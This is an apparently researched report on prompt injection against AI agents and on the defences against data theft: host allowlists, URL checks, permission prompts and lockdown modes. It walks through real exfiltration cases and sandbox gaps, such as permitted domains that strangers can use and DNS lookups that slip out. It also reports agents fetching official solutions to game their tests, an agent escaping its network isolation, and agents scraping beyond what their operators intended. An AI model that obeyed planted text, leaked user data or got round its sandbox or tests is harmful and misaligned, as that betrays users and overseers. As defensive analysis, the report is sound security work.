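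In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud acknowledged sending such instructions to agents that were using its service. A developer had been using an agent to query Alibaba Cloud through its official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, requests to several services began to fail, and some of the error responses contained a long passage of English text written for the agent.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the information requested in the text: the user's login name and email address, the computer's public IP address, details of any cloud server involved, and the address of the project's code repository. The agent was also to give its name and model, read from local settings, and its task, instructions, limits and tools. The developer, who described the incident on the Chinese forum V2EX, pointed out that the cloud queries needed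 none of this.

The developer then tried to trace the text's source. Using a separate program to repeat the requests, the developer found that the server's certificate, which proves its identity, was valid for Alibaba's own domain. The developer's computer had no extra certificate that would have let someone else alter the traffic. The text also appeared when a different program sent the request, but only if the request carried the exact string that identifies Alibaba's tool. With small changes to that string, the server returned ordinary errors. These checks suggested that the text came from Alibaba's service and not from a tampered copy of the tool, but they were all run on one person's machine. Another forum user tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not.

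In a statement on the social network Weibo on 2 December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that a user's frequent calls through an agent had triggered a security policy, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment in which the task was running. The purpose was to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and Alibaba said it would use the details only for security. It promised that in future it would use such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of abuse, and would no longer return them as prompts.

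This explanation may explain why the other user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, since someone who hadn't triggered the policy would have received normal replies. It doesn't explain why a single request with the right identifier was enough to produce the text. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left a trace on the developer's set-up, but nobody has confirmed this.

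Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, reports that the agent was supposed to send its answer to an address on Alibaba's own domain. A user of the service might well allowlist that whole domain, which would have let the answer through. Cornelißen also reports that Alibaba has not published a security advisory or confirmed that the promised change is in place.

A similar text had appeared elsewhere about 40 minutes before the developer's requests began to fail. A website that James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, was testing had served it to his AI testing tool, and he published it. Cornelißen says the wording matched, including the error code, but that no one has confirmed a connection. If the two cases are related, Alibaba may not be the only company to have used this text.

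In the Alibaba case, the text reached at least one agent's tool results, but it is unknown whether any agent obeyed it. The developer supplied none of the information and never contacted the return address. The Hacker News found no evidence that any other agent had sent the data. Alibaba operates the receiving server and could probably check, but it has not said whether it received any.

### Agents that wrote to a stranger's mailbox

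One group of live agents provides evidence for all three claims, including a record from the receiving end. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran on Tencent's cloud between 28 September and 8 October 2026. The agents were trying to use data from Alibaba's map service, Amap, to answer everyday questions about places in China, such as which entrance most visitors to a zoo use.

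The researchers published a preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still running, and then saw a message suggesting that the agents had become aware of it. In response, they added text to the report, invisible to human readers, that advertised a service for looking up web data on request. The researchers ran the service themselves with the help of a Claude agent.

Several agents wrote to the service. In one exchange, the researchers asked an agent which model it was and whether it was communicating with others. It answered only that it was an automated research agent checking a public fact about a map. The researchers then helped with its question and asked about the system it ran on, but told it to leave out any secrets. Seven minutes later, it replied that it was in a restricted Tencent sandbox with no direct internet connection, and that its traffic passed through a proxy.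 It declined to describe its processes or network settings, citing security.

An agent's description of itself is weak evidence of its identity. Some of these agents called themselves Claude, which Eicher and colleagues think was probably a mistake. The researchers' technical evidence also pointed to Tencent, and *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (Amir, 2026) reports that Tencent has admitted it was testing the agents.

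Hidden text on a web page led live agents to contact strangers, and at least one agent disclosed something about its operator's systems. The agents sent these messages themselves, despite whatever limits the proxy imposed. The disclosure was minor, and the published exchange contains no credentials or personal data. The text worked by offering help with the agents' existing task, and they had been using outside services before they saw it. An office assistant with a narrower task might have ignored the offer.

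Most of what these agents did did not depend on text planted by an attacker. They made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, which Eicher and colleagues attribute to the agents trying to answer the questions they had been given. Tencent called some of the behaviour unintended. An agent can therefore send requests its operator never wanted even when no attacker is involved, so a strange request in a log does not prove that prompt injection occurred.

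### Reports of attacks on organisations

According to 商傳媒's *提示注入攻擊威脅企業 AI 代理與 RAG 管道 設計缺陷成駭客目標* (2026), a news report in Chinese, the security company CrowdStrike recorded attackers inserting malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. This figure sounds more alarming than the cases above but comes with less detail. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but it also investigates break-ins, so it may see incidents that never become public.

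The figure doesn't show whether an outsider planted the prompts in content that an agent read, which would be indirect prompt injection, or an intruder who already controlled a computer entered them directly. It also doesn't show how often data left, or whether the AI tool, another program or the intruder sent it. The same news report gives an 89% annual rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI, which isn't a measure of attacks on agents.

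Cornelißen mentions a more specific case involving ARTEX, a framework for testing the security of computer systems. The framework marked its tools' results as untrusted, but the model executed a planted command anyway. This matches the eBay experiment, where warnings and delimiters had only a weak effect. Cornelißen does not report that any data was sent out, so the case is evidence only that the model acted on planted text.

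### Why documented harm is so rare

Few thefts have been documented, which could mean that few attackers try or that most successful attacks go unnoticed. The web searches support the first explanation for public pages, where both teams found few attempts at theft, most of them crude. The searches can't show which explanation is right for email, documents and other private channels, where an attacker can target a particular company without leaving anything for a crawler to find.

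An attack through those channels would be hard to recognise. The user may see only a normal answer, as in the eBay experiment, and the company's network monitoring may miss the request or record only a connection to a familiar service. In the Alibaba Cloud case, that service would have been the one the agent was querying.

A network log can show where a suspicious request went, but not which passage in the prompt led the model to send it. To find that passage, an investigator needs the full prompt and the record of tool calls, which the agent's operator may not have kept. Companies also have reasons to limit these records, because they can contain private data that an attacker would want.

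The planted text may have disappeared by then. A third of the texts that Khodayari and colleagues looked for in ordinary page elements were gone by January 2026, and a malicious site could remove its text much sooner or show investigators a different page. Running the agent again might not help either, because its behaviour varies between runs.

The public record probably also overrepresents demonstrations and underrepresents real incidents because incentives to publish differ, though nobody can say how large the imbalance is. Researchers gain recognition or customers from a successful demonstration. A company whose agent has leaked data may have to tell the people affected, but it has little reason to publish the prompt and tool calls that would establish the cause. An attacker with a reliable method has good reason to keep it secret.

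Cornelißen advises companies whose agents use cloud command-line tools to search their agent transcripts, command histories and proxy logs from late November onwards for the text from the Alibaba case. If they find it, the next step is to check whether the agent then read local settings or sent anything to the return address. A company that kept none of these records has no direct way to find out whether its agent responded.

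## Allowlists of permitted hosts, and how they have failed

A host allowlist permits requests only to named hosts, however persuasive the planted text is. In the eBay experiment, an allowlist stopped all 30 forbidden requests. Allowlists in real products have failed several times since 2025, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### How an allowlist handles a request

An allowlist blocks all outgoing traffic except to destinations the operator has permitted. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents a design for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It recommends listing permitted destinations by hostname because the IP addresses of outside services change.

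Every request has to pass through a proxy, a program that makes connections on the agent's behalf and checks each requested hostname against the allowlist. A firewall rejects traffic that doesn't go through the proxy. In *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that runs agents in small virtual machines, an ordinary entry permits one exact hostname on the standard web ports, and a wildcard entry permits all of a domain's subdomains.

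The proxy also has to look up the numerical address behind the name. The owner of a domain can point it at a different address at any time, including one inside the operator's own network. The Tracekit Box proxy therefore looks up the name once, refuses addresses reserved for internal use, and connects only to the address it has checked. *Sandlock* (2026) is stricter. It looks up every permitted name when the sandbox starts, keeps those addresses for the whole session, and doesn't accept wildcards. An agent presumably loses access to any service whose address changes during a long session.

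Some proxies also check the path (the part of a URL after the hostname) and the method, which indicates whether a request is reading a page or submitting data. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy can normally read the host but not the path or method. To read those, it has to decrypt the traffic, which works only if the programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system whose sandboxes have such a certificate installed.

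*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company General Reasoning built rules restricting URL paths and HTTP methods while training groups of agents. The agents had been using the network to find answers to their own tests, without any attacker involved. In one audit of coding tasks, 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the task's repository or its official solution from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

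Some tasks needed GitHub during setup, so it couldn't always be blocked completely. General Reasoning's proxy therefore applies one policy during setup, then closes any remaining connections and switches to a stricter policy before the agent's first command. The finer rules still required detailed knowledge of each task. The fix was also available in later versions of the project on a public package registry, which many tasks needed, and in copies of the project under other owners' names.

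Finally, the proxy keeps a log. Beam's logs record which sandbox sent each request, and an investigator would need this, among other records, to trace a leak. The General Reasoning proxy also has an audit mode, which logs the requests it would have refused but lets them through. Operators can use this mode to find out what an agent needs, but the allowlist gives no protection until they start enforcing it.

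### Why the agent must not be able to change the rules

A steered agent with a shell can change settings on the computer it uses. General Reasoning's agents had administrator access inside their sandbox, so Zarov and colleagues trusted nothing in it and enforced the network rules from outside, with a proxy and a network policy.

Developers often direct programs to a proxy through settings inside the sandbox. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an account of training coding agents at Snowflake, points out that the model can see and remove these settings, so they provide a connection but don't contain the agent. Another Snowflake system, *SNAS* (2026), checks each connection twice outside the sandbox, first on the host machine and then at a proxy. The proxy's copy of the policy is cryptographically signed so that tampering can be detected.

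Even a correctly placed rule may not be active. The operators of *Sandman* (2026), a service that runs sandboxes for training agents, checked six sandboxes labeled as having no outgoing access. All six could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the sandbox-creation software installed the block. They have since changed the software to reject the label unless it also installs the block.

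Some operators therefore test the restriction before each run. In Arctic-SWE, every sandbox tries at startup to reach three addresses that the policy should block, and the run fails if any of them responds. *Permission Denied* (2026) runs a wider set of checks, including attempts to get around the rules. Such tests can reveal that a policy isn't in force, but they can't show that every route is closed.

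### What "by construction" assumes

People who favour allowlists sometimes argue that they block data theft "by construction", meaning that the protection follows from the design and doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The argument is valid, but only under certain conditions. Let $A$ be the set of hosts on the list, $C$ the set of hosts to which the agent can actually send data, and $R$ the set of hosts from which an attacker can obtain that data. The attacker gets nothing if $C$ and $R$ have no host in common. If the allowlist works, $C$ is contained in $A$, so

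$$C \subseteq A \quad\text{and}\quad A \cap R = \emptyset \quad\Rightarrow\quad C \cap R = \emptyset$$

$C$ is contained in $A$ only if the restriction covers every route out of the system and the software applies the list correctly. An operator can inspect and test both conditions. $A$ and $R$ have nothing in common only if no permitted host passes data to an attacker, now or later. That depends on how other organisations run their services, which the operator may have no way to check.

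The eBay test met all of these conditions, because the researchers' server wasn't on the allowlist and the permitted hosts gave them no other way to collect the data. The argument also applies only to data theft. If planted text steers an agent into deleting files on a permitted host, the agent does harm without sending anything to a forbidden one.

### Permitted hosts that accept data from anyone

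Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only a short list of hosts, including Anthropic's own API. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed that text planted in a document could make the agent send a user's files out through that API. According to PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the API accepted the files for someone else's account. The leaked test file contained financial figures and partial social security numbers, and the agent never asked for approval.

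The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, PromptArmor got Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records, although attackers had succeeded least often against that model in the Gray Swan competition. PromptArmor doesn't say how many attempts either test took.

The researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic's guidance for Cowork told users to avoid giving it access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. Willison, quoted by PromptArmor, thought it unfair to ask this of non-programmers. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine.

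Every Anthropic customer uses the same API, so a list of hostnames can't separate the user's account from a stranger's. To stop this leak, the proxy would have had to check whose account each request was for.

The leak from the email service Superhuman, which PromptArmor also found, had a similar cause. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email could make the assistant send out the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical. Superhuman let the assistant's replies load images only from a list of permitted sites, but Willison explains that the list included a Google domain that also hosts online forms. Anyone can create a form there and read what is submitted to it. Superhuman had fixed the leak by the time Willison wrote about it on 12 January 2026.

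Google's Antigravity coding tool also limited its browser to a list of domains by default. In November 2025, PromptArmor found that the default list included a public service that records incoming requests for developers to inspect. An attacker could create an address on that service and read whatever the agent sent to it. Google's page for security researchers listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue that the company was working to fix.

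Google could have avoided this failure fairly easily, because the service exists to record requests. The Superhuman and Cowork cases are harder to prevent. A company may have good reasons to permit a large provider's domain, but some of the provider's services may accept data from strangers. EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the two Microsoft Copilot leaks described earlier, also went through a large provider's permitted services. Willison calls it "a tricky proposition" to find domains that nobody can use to leak data.

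Long lists make this harder. *Permission Denied*, for example, uses a list of 205 domains that software developers commonly need. Suppose each of them had an independent 1% chance of giving strangers a way to collect data. The chance that at least one did would be

$$1 - 0.99^{205} \approx 0.87$$

The 1% figure is illustrative and probably too low for an allowlist that includes sites where anyone can open an account and publish files.

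### A permitted domain that had lapsed

Salesforce's Agentforce platform lets companies run agents on their customer records. Many of these companies also take sales enquiries through a public web form, so a stranger could plant text in an enquiry that an employee would later ask the agent about. Noma Security discovered the resulting leak in 2025 and named it ForcedLeak.

Salesforce had given browsers a list of sites its pages could load images from, but one domain on the list had expired. Noma's researchers registered it and received customer data in their server's logs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the weakness a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

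According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025, Salesforce acknowledged it three days later and deployed a fix on 8 September, and the details became public on 25 September. Salesforce regained control of the domain and began blocking its agents from sending output to URLs outside a trusted list, according to The Hacker News (2025).

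The entry was presumably safe when Salesforce added it. Operators allow a domain because they trust the organisation that owns it, but the domain can change hands without anyone editing the list. A proxy or browser that enforces the list correctly would then still send data to the new owner. Salesforce's fix relies on another list, which also has to be kept up to date.

### Faults in the software that enforced the list

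Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a network sandbox that sends all outgoing traffic through an allowlist proxy on the user's computer. Anthropic made the sandbox generally available on 20 October 2025, and researchers later found two faults that had been present from the start.

The first flaw affected users who had chosen the strictest setting, an empty list of permitted domains. The sandbox didn't properly enforce that restriction. The official advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), credits the GitHub user bendrucker with the report. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code on 26 November 2025.

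The advisory rates the fault (CVE-2025-66479) as low severity and attributes it to a software library that Claude Code uses, without naming Claude Code. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, objected that few Claude Code users had heard of the library. A team with the affected setting therefore couldn't have known that its sandbox was effectively off, and received no notice afterwards. The low rating is also hard to understand for that team, which had chosen to block all network access but whose sandbox could have allowed unrestricted access for five weeks.

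Guan found the second fault, in how the sandbox matched hostnames. The filter and the operating system could parse the same hostname differently, so the filter could approve one host while the computer connected to another. Guan pointed out that an attacker could combine this with prompt injection to steal passwords and access tokens.

Guan and Anthropic disagree about when the fault was fixed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports Guan's view that it lasted until version 2.1.90 in April 2026. Anthropic replied that its own team had found the fault and fixed it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. On either account, the faulty filter was in use for more than five months, and both faults were present for the first five weeks.

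Anthropic closed Guan's report as a duplicate. It didn't assign the second fault a CVE number or mention it in the release notes, although the code change was public. The early fix helped users who updated promptly, but those who postponed updates had no way to know that this one mattered.

In both cases, a user could have chosen the permitted hosts perfectly and still had no reliable protection.

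### Routes the restriction did not cover

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for building and running agents. Its Code Interpreter runs code that agents write, and AWS originally described the interpreter's "Sandbox" mode as providing complete isolation with no external access. The mode amounted to an allowlist with one entry, because code could still reach Amazon's S3 storage service. To allow this access, AWS had left name lookups enabled for any domain, and researchers showed that code could use these lookups to send data out and receive commands.

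BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, reported the gap to AWS on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it within three days. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November, but told BeyondTrust on 17 November that it had withdrawn the fix and was working on a better one. On the same day, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 independently reported the same gap. In December, AWS decided to leave the behaviour unchanged and update its documentation.

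When BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, AWS maintained that the service was operating as expected and that S3 needed the lookups, as The Hacker News (2026) also reported. AWS advised customers who needed complete isolation to use VPC mode instead. It closed the gap on 15 April, so March reports that call it unfixed are out of date. AWS's documentation now describes Sandbox mode as giving "limited external network access".

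VPC mode may not block DNS lookups on its own. Gębala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, reports a test on 26 April in which Sandbox mode had become stricter, but VPC mode still let lookups out unless the customer added a DNS firewall, which filters them by name. This is one engineer's test, but it agrees with AWS's advice to Unit 42 to combine VPC mode with a DNS firewall.

A DNS firewall used as the only filter leaves a different gap. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for coding agents, warns that such a firewall doesn't stop connections made directly to an IP address, since those don't need a DNS lookup. An operator has to restrict both lookups and connections.

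Atlassian's Rovo, an agent that works across products such as Jira, had a simpler gap. An administrator could turn off web search for a whole organisation, but this didn't remove the tool that opened web pages. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that text planted in an uploaded file could still make Rovo send Jira tickets and internal documents to an outside website. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026, and Atlassian thanked it and gave it a case number. PromptArmor published its findings more than two months later, when it had heard nothing else and Rovo was still vulnerable.

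An administrator could reasonably have expected the search setting to keep Rovo off the web, although it was never a host allowlist. As with the Codex sandbox, restricting one tool doesn't guarantee that the others are restricted. Running all the tools behind a proxy that every connection has to pass through avoids this problem.

### What the failures had in common

| Case | Condition that failed | Fix |
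|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity | No permitted host passes data to an attacker | Known issue, with work under way in November 2025 |
| Superhuman | No permitted host passes data to an attacker | Fixed by 12 January 2026 |
| Claude Cowork | No permitted host passes data to an attacker | Update under way after disclosure |
| Salesforce ForcedLeak | No permitted host passes data to an attacker | Six weeks after the report |
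| Claude Code, no domains listed | The software applies the list correctly | 26 November 2025 |
| Claude Code, name matching | The software applies the list correctly | 31 March 2026, according to Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | The restriction covers every route | 226 days after the first report |
| Atlassian Rovo | The restriction covers every route | None more than two months after the report |

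A simple connection test would probably have exposed two of these eight failures, the first Claude Code fault and Rovo's search setting. In either case, an ordinary request to an outside page could have succeeded when it should have failed. The same test would have missed the AgentCore gap, because BeyondTrust's researchers couldn't connect to their server, as intended, but the name lookup still reached them.

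Connection tests would not have caught the four cases in which the allowlist itself was unsafe, because the proxy or browser was permitting only what it was configured to permit. Finding those weaknesses requires reviewing each permitted service, including who owns its domain and whether strangers can receive data through it. A permitted site may also redirect a request to another address, a problem that exact-URL checks must handle too.

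Network isolation can also fail without an attacker. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that an agent under internal evaluation had got past its network isolation and reached Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. The agent wasn't a deployed product, and no outsider had steered it.

### How often allowlists fail

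No public figure shows how often allowlists fail in use. The eight cases can't provide one, because nobody knows how many other allowlists were in use or how many of those had similar weaknesses. Podala Narasimha also reports no measured attack success rates for a design that relies heavily on restricting outgoing traffic.

A figure for allowlists would also require a different kind of measurement from those used for models. Repeated trials give a useful rate for a model because its behaviour varies between runs, but an allowlist usually either has a gap or doesn't. Thirty successful blocks in a laboratory show that one list stopped one destination, and a thousand more would add little. An attacker who knows of a gap can likely use it whenever the agent attempts the request, until somebody closes it.

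A better measure would be the share of deployed allowlists that have at least one usable gap. To estimate it, researchers would have to examine a representative sample of products, checking the permitted services and every route out. Operators' logs can't replace such a study, because a leak may look like ordinary traffic or not be logged.

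## Checks on the exact address, and asking the user

A host allowlist suits an agent that needs only a few known services, but not one that does open-ended research on the web. OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites in ChatGPT.

The first is redirects, where a website answers a request with a different address that the browser loads automatically. Many legitimate sites forward visitors this way. If a safeguard checks only the first address, an attacker may be able to route a request through a trusted site to their own server. A proxy that checks every connection would also check the second host, so redirects mainly defeat safeguards that check a link once, before opening it.

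The second reason, according to OpenAI, is that a strict list can train people to click through warnings without thinking. Users visit many sites besides the few most popular ones, so a strict list produces many warnings about harmless pages.

### OpenAI's index of public addresses

In January 2026, OpenAI described a check of whether an exact address is already public, regardless of the site's reputation. A crawler scans public web pages, much as a search engine does, and records their addresses in an index. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.

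Before the agent automatically loads an address, the software checks the index for an exact match. If there is one, the page loads. Otherwise, the software either prompts the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

The check works because most attacks of this kind put the private data in a new address. The crawler never had access to that data, so the new address is very unlikely to be in the index. The check also makes redirects less dangerous, because a request to a public address gives the server no private data to forward.

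OpenAI says the check is meant to stop the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". The data can still be sent if the user continues past the warning. OpenAI also says that the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy, remove harmful instructions from it, or stop a site from trying to manipulate the user. The guarantee concerns only the address, so it wouldn't cover data that an agent typed into a form.

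OpenAI's post doesn't report how often harmless pages fail the check. A newly published page or an address generated for one customer could easily be missing from the index. If that happens often, users will see many of the unnecessary warnings that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

### What can still leak

OpenAI's earlier checks on addresses could be bypassed. Johann Rehberger's Embrace The Red post, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, recounts some of this history. Rehberger reported the problem in ChatGPT in early 2023, and OpenAI introduced its first check that December without explaining how it decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger later found ways around it. The security company Tenable also bypassed an earlier version by using a domain that the check always accepted.

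After ShadowLeak, the Deep Research leak described earlier, OpenAI restricted the addresses ChatGPT could open. Radware then found a gap in this restriction. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a January 2026 news report, OpenAI responded by tightening the rule for links found in emails, which ChatGPT could still open if, for example, they appeared in a public index.

Rehberger calls the current design a significant improvement but not a complete solution. Attacks have become more complex, but small amounts of information can still leak, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper. Even without an attacker, an agent that opens a public page about a rare illness reveals to the site that someone is interested in that illness. Rehberger suggests limiting repeated visits to the same address within a session, which would make leaks harder but not impossible.

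Rehberger also worries that some of OpenAI's developers won't know about the check and will leave it out of their products. The ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS lacked the earlier version of the check. PromptArmor describes a similar omission in OpenAI's log viewer, where developers review past conversations. Even if an app blocked a malicious reply, a developer who opened that conversation in the viewer could still trigger the request.

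### Anthropic's ban on addresses the model composes

Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool* states that Claude may not construct URLs itself when using this tool. In the early 2026 version of the guide, the tool could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, either in the user's messages, in the results of tools run by the developer, or in earlier web searches and fetches.

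An attacker who writes a page in advance doesn't know the reader's secrets and so can't put them in a link. Claude may have the secrets in its context, but under this rule the software won't open an address that Claude has written. Unlike OpenAI's check, the rule doesn't need an index, so a user can give Claude the address of a page that no crawler has found.

Willison welcomed the rule in September 2025 but pointed out that developers often insert outside text, such as an email, into the part of the prompt labelled as the user's message. Any address in that text then counts as one the user supplied. Anthropic acknowledges in its guide that some risk remains, and advises developers concerned about data theft to disable the tool, cap the number of fetches or allow only known domains.

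In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that attackers could get around the rule because Claude could also open links inside pages it had already fetched. An attacker's page could therefore supply further permitted addresses. Willison (2026) reports that Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer from the ordinary Claude chat product, which keeps memories of past conversations. Anthropic fixed this by preventing the tool from opening links found in fetched pages.

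Anthropic did not pay Paul a reward, saying it had already identified the problem internally. If so, it knew about the problem while users were still exposed. The fix makes the tool less useful because following links from one page to the next is an ordinary part of research. Claude now has to find the next page through a search or get its address from the user.

### Showing the user what would be sent

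In March 2026, OpenAI described its Safe Url system as a way to detect when information learned in a conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. The system covers page visits in the Atlas browser and both searches and page visits in Deep Research. Apps and documents that run code inside ChatGPT are similarly kept in a sandbox that asks for the user's consent when it detects unexpected communication.

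Other permission controls are less consistent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most either asked for approval often or let a model decide, with little explanation or user control. The researchers found no way for users to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

Showing people more information seems to help them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

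| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The second row is closest to a prompt that shows the data about to leave, though the study didn't test Safe Url. People still approved 43% of the unsafe actions. One reason is that the details of a request can look harmless alone. In one scenario, the user had allowed an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent proposed sending that auditor a file with an ordinary name. The file contained raw invoice data, but people could tell that only from the earlier steps. Two-thirds of the unsafe actions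 in the study depended on earlier steps in this way.

With only 20 people per version, the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain. Hossain and colleagues say their data are compatible with no difference between the last two rows.

### How often people approve dangerous requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This sounds careless, but most prompts concern safe commands that users should approve. Suppose a share $d$ of prompts are dangerous, and users reject a share $c$ of the dangerous ones and a share $f$ of the safe ones. Then

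$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - dc - (1-d)f$$

If one approval prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, users who reject every dangerous command and 2.9% of safe ones approve 97.0% of prompts, as do users who reject no dangerous commands and 3.0% of safe ones. The approval rate is therefore almost useless for estimating $c$, the share of dangerous commands that users catch, which is what matters for security.

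To measure $c$ directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts.

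Anthropic published this study to support a product change, and the testers had less reason to be careful than real users because they weren't working on their own code. Still, the decline over a session fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did much better, perhaps partly because half of the requests they had to judge safe or unsafe should have been rejected, a much higher share than in ordinary use.

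Other research gives some idea of why people approve. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described approving commands without examining them. In a separate experiment, 36 programmers readily noticed faults in an agent's code that caused a visible failure, but often missed hidden defects while feeling confident about the code. A leaked secret usually causes no visible failure, so users may miss that too.

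*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. A permission system that learns from past approvals could therefore learn to allow requests that nobody had considered. The study suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse, which would include sending private data to a stranger.

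Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without individual approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some fell into both groups). Because the study covered only reported incidents, its figures don't measure how often skipping prompts leads to harm.

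People may also read a prompt and approve something they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions. Those asked about every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond their assigned task. They were clearly distinguishing between actions, since 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight and only 21% approved a public post saying that they were travelling. Some may have welcomed the extra help.

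Yan also tested whether people did better when they set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or sending information. Participants who set rules blocked only 40% of the actions outside the task, compared with 60% for those asked every time. The main problem was that they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one.

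### Letting a model review the requests

Anthropic responded by replacing most prompts with auto mode, which combines the injection probes and action classifier described earlier. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

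The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, or 89.0%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total only to 89.6%.

A more careful reviewer might add more protection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that in the cases it missed, the classifier usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode when the stakes are high.

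Anthropic also commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This shows little about auto mode itself, because the average success rate without any extra safeguards was only 0.09%. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack by Rehberger in which an ordinary request to summarize a page led to Claude Code running hostile code. The attack worked up to 80% of the time. Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed.

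### Turning off the routes out

Some users can avoid these judgements by giving up features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at particular risk, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. The mode also limits or turns off images in replies, Deep Research, agent mode, file downloads, live connections to other services, and network access from Canvas. Several of the leaks described earlier depended on one of these features. Planted text in a stored page could still distort an answer, but the model would have fewer ways to send data out.

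The main exception is connected apps. Some organisations depend on them, so administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available in Lockdown Mode. An attacker could still receive data through an app that can send messages or create shared files, so administrators have to review each action they permit.

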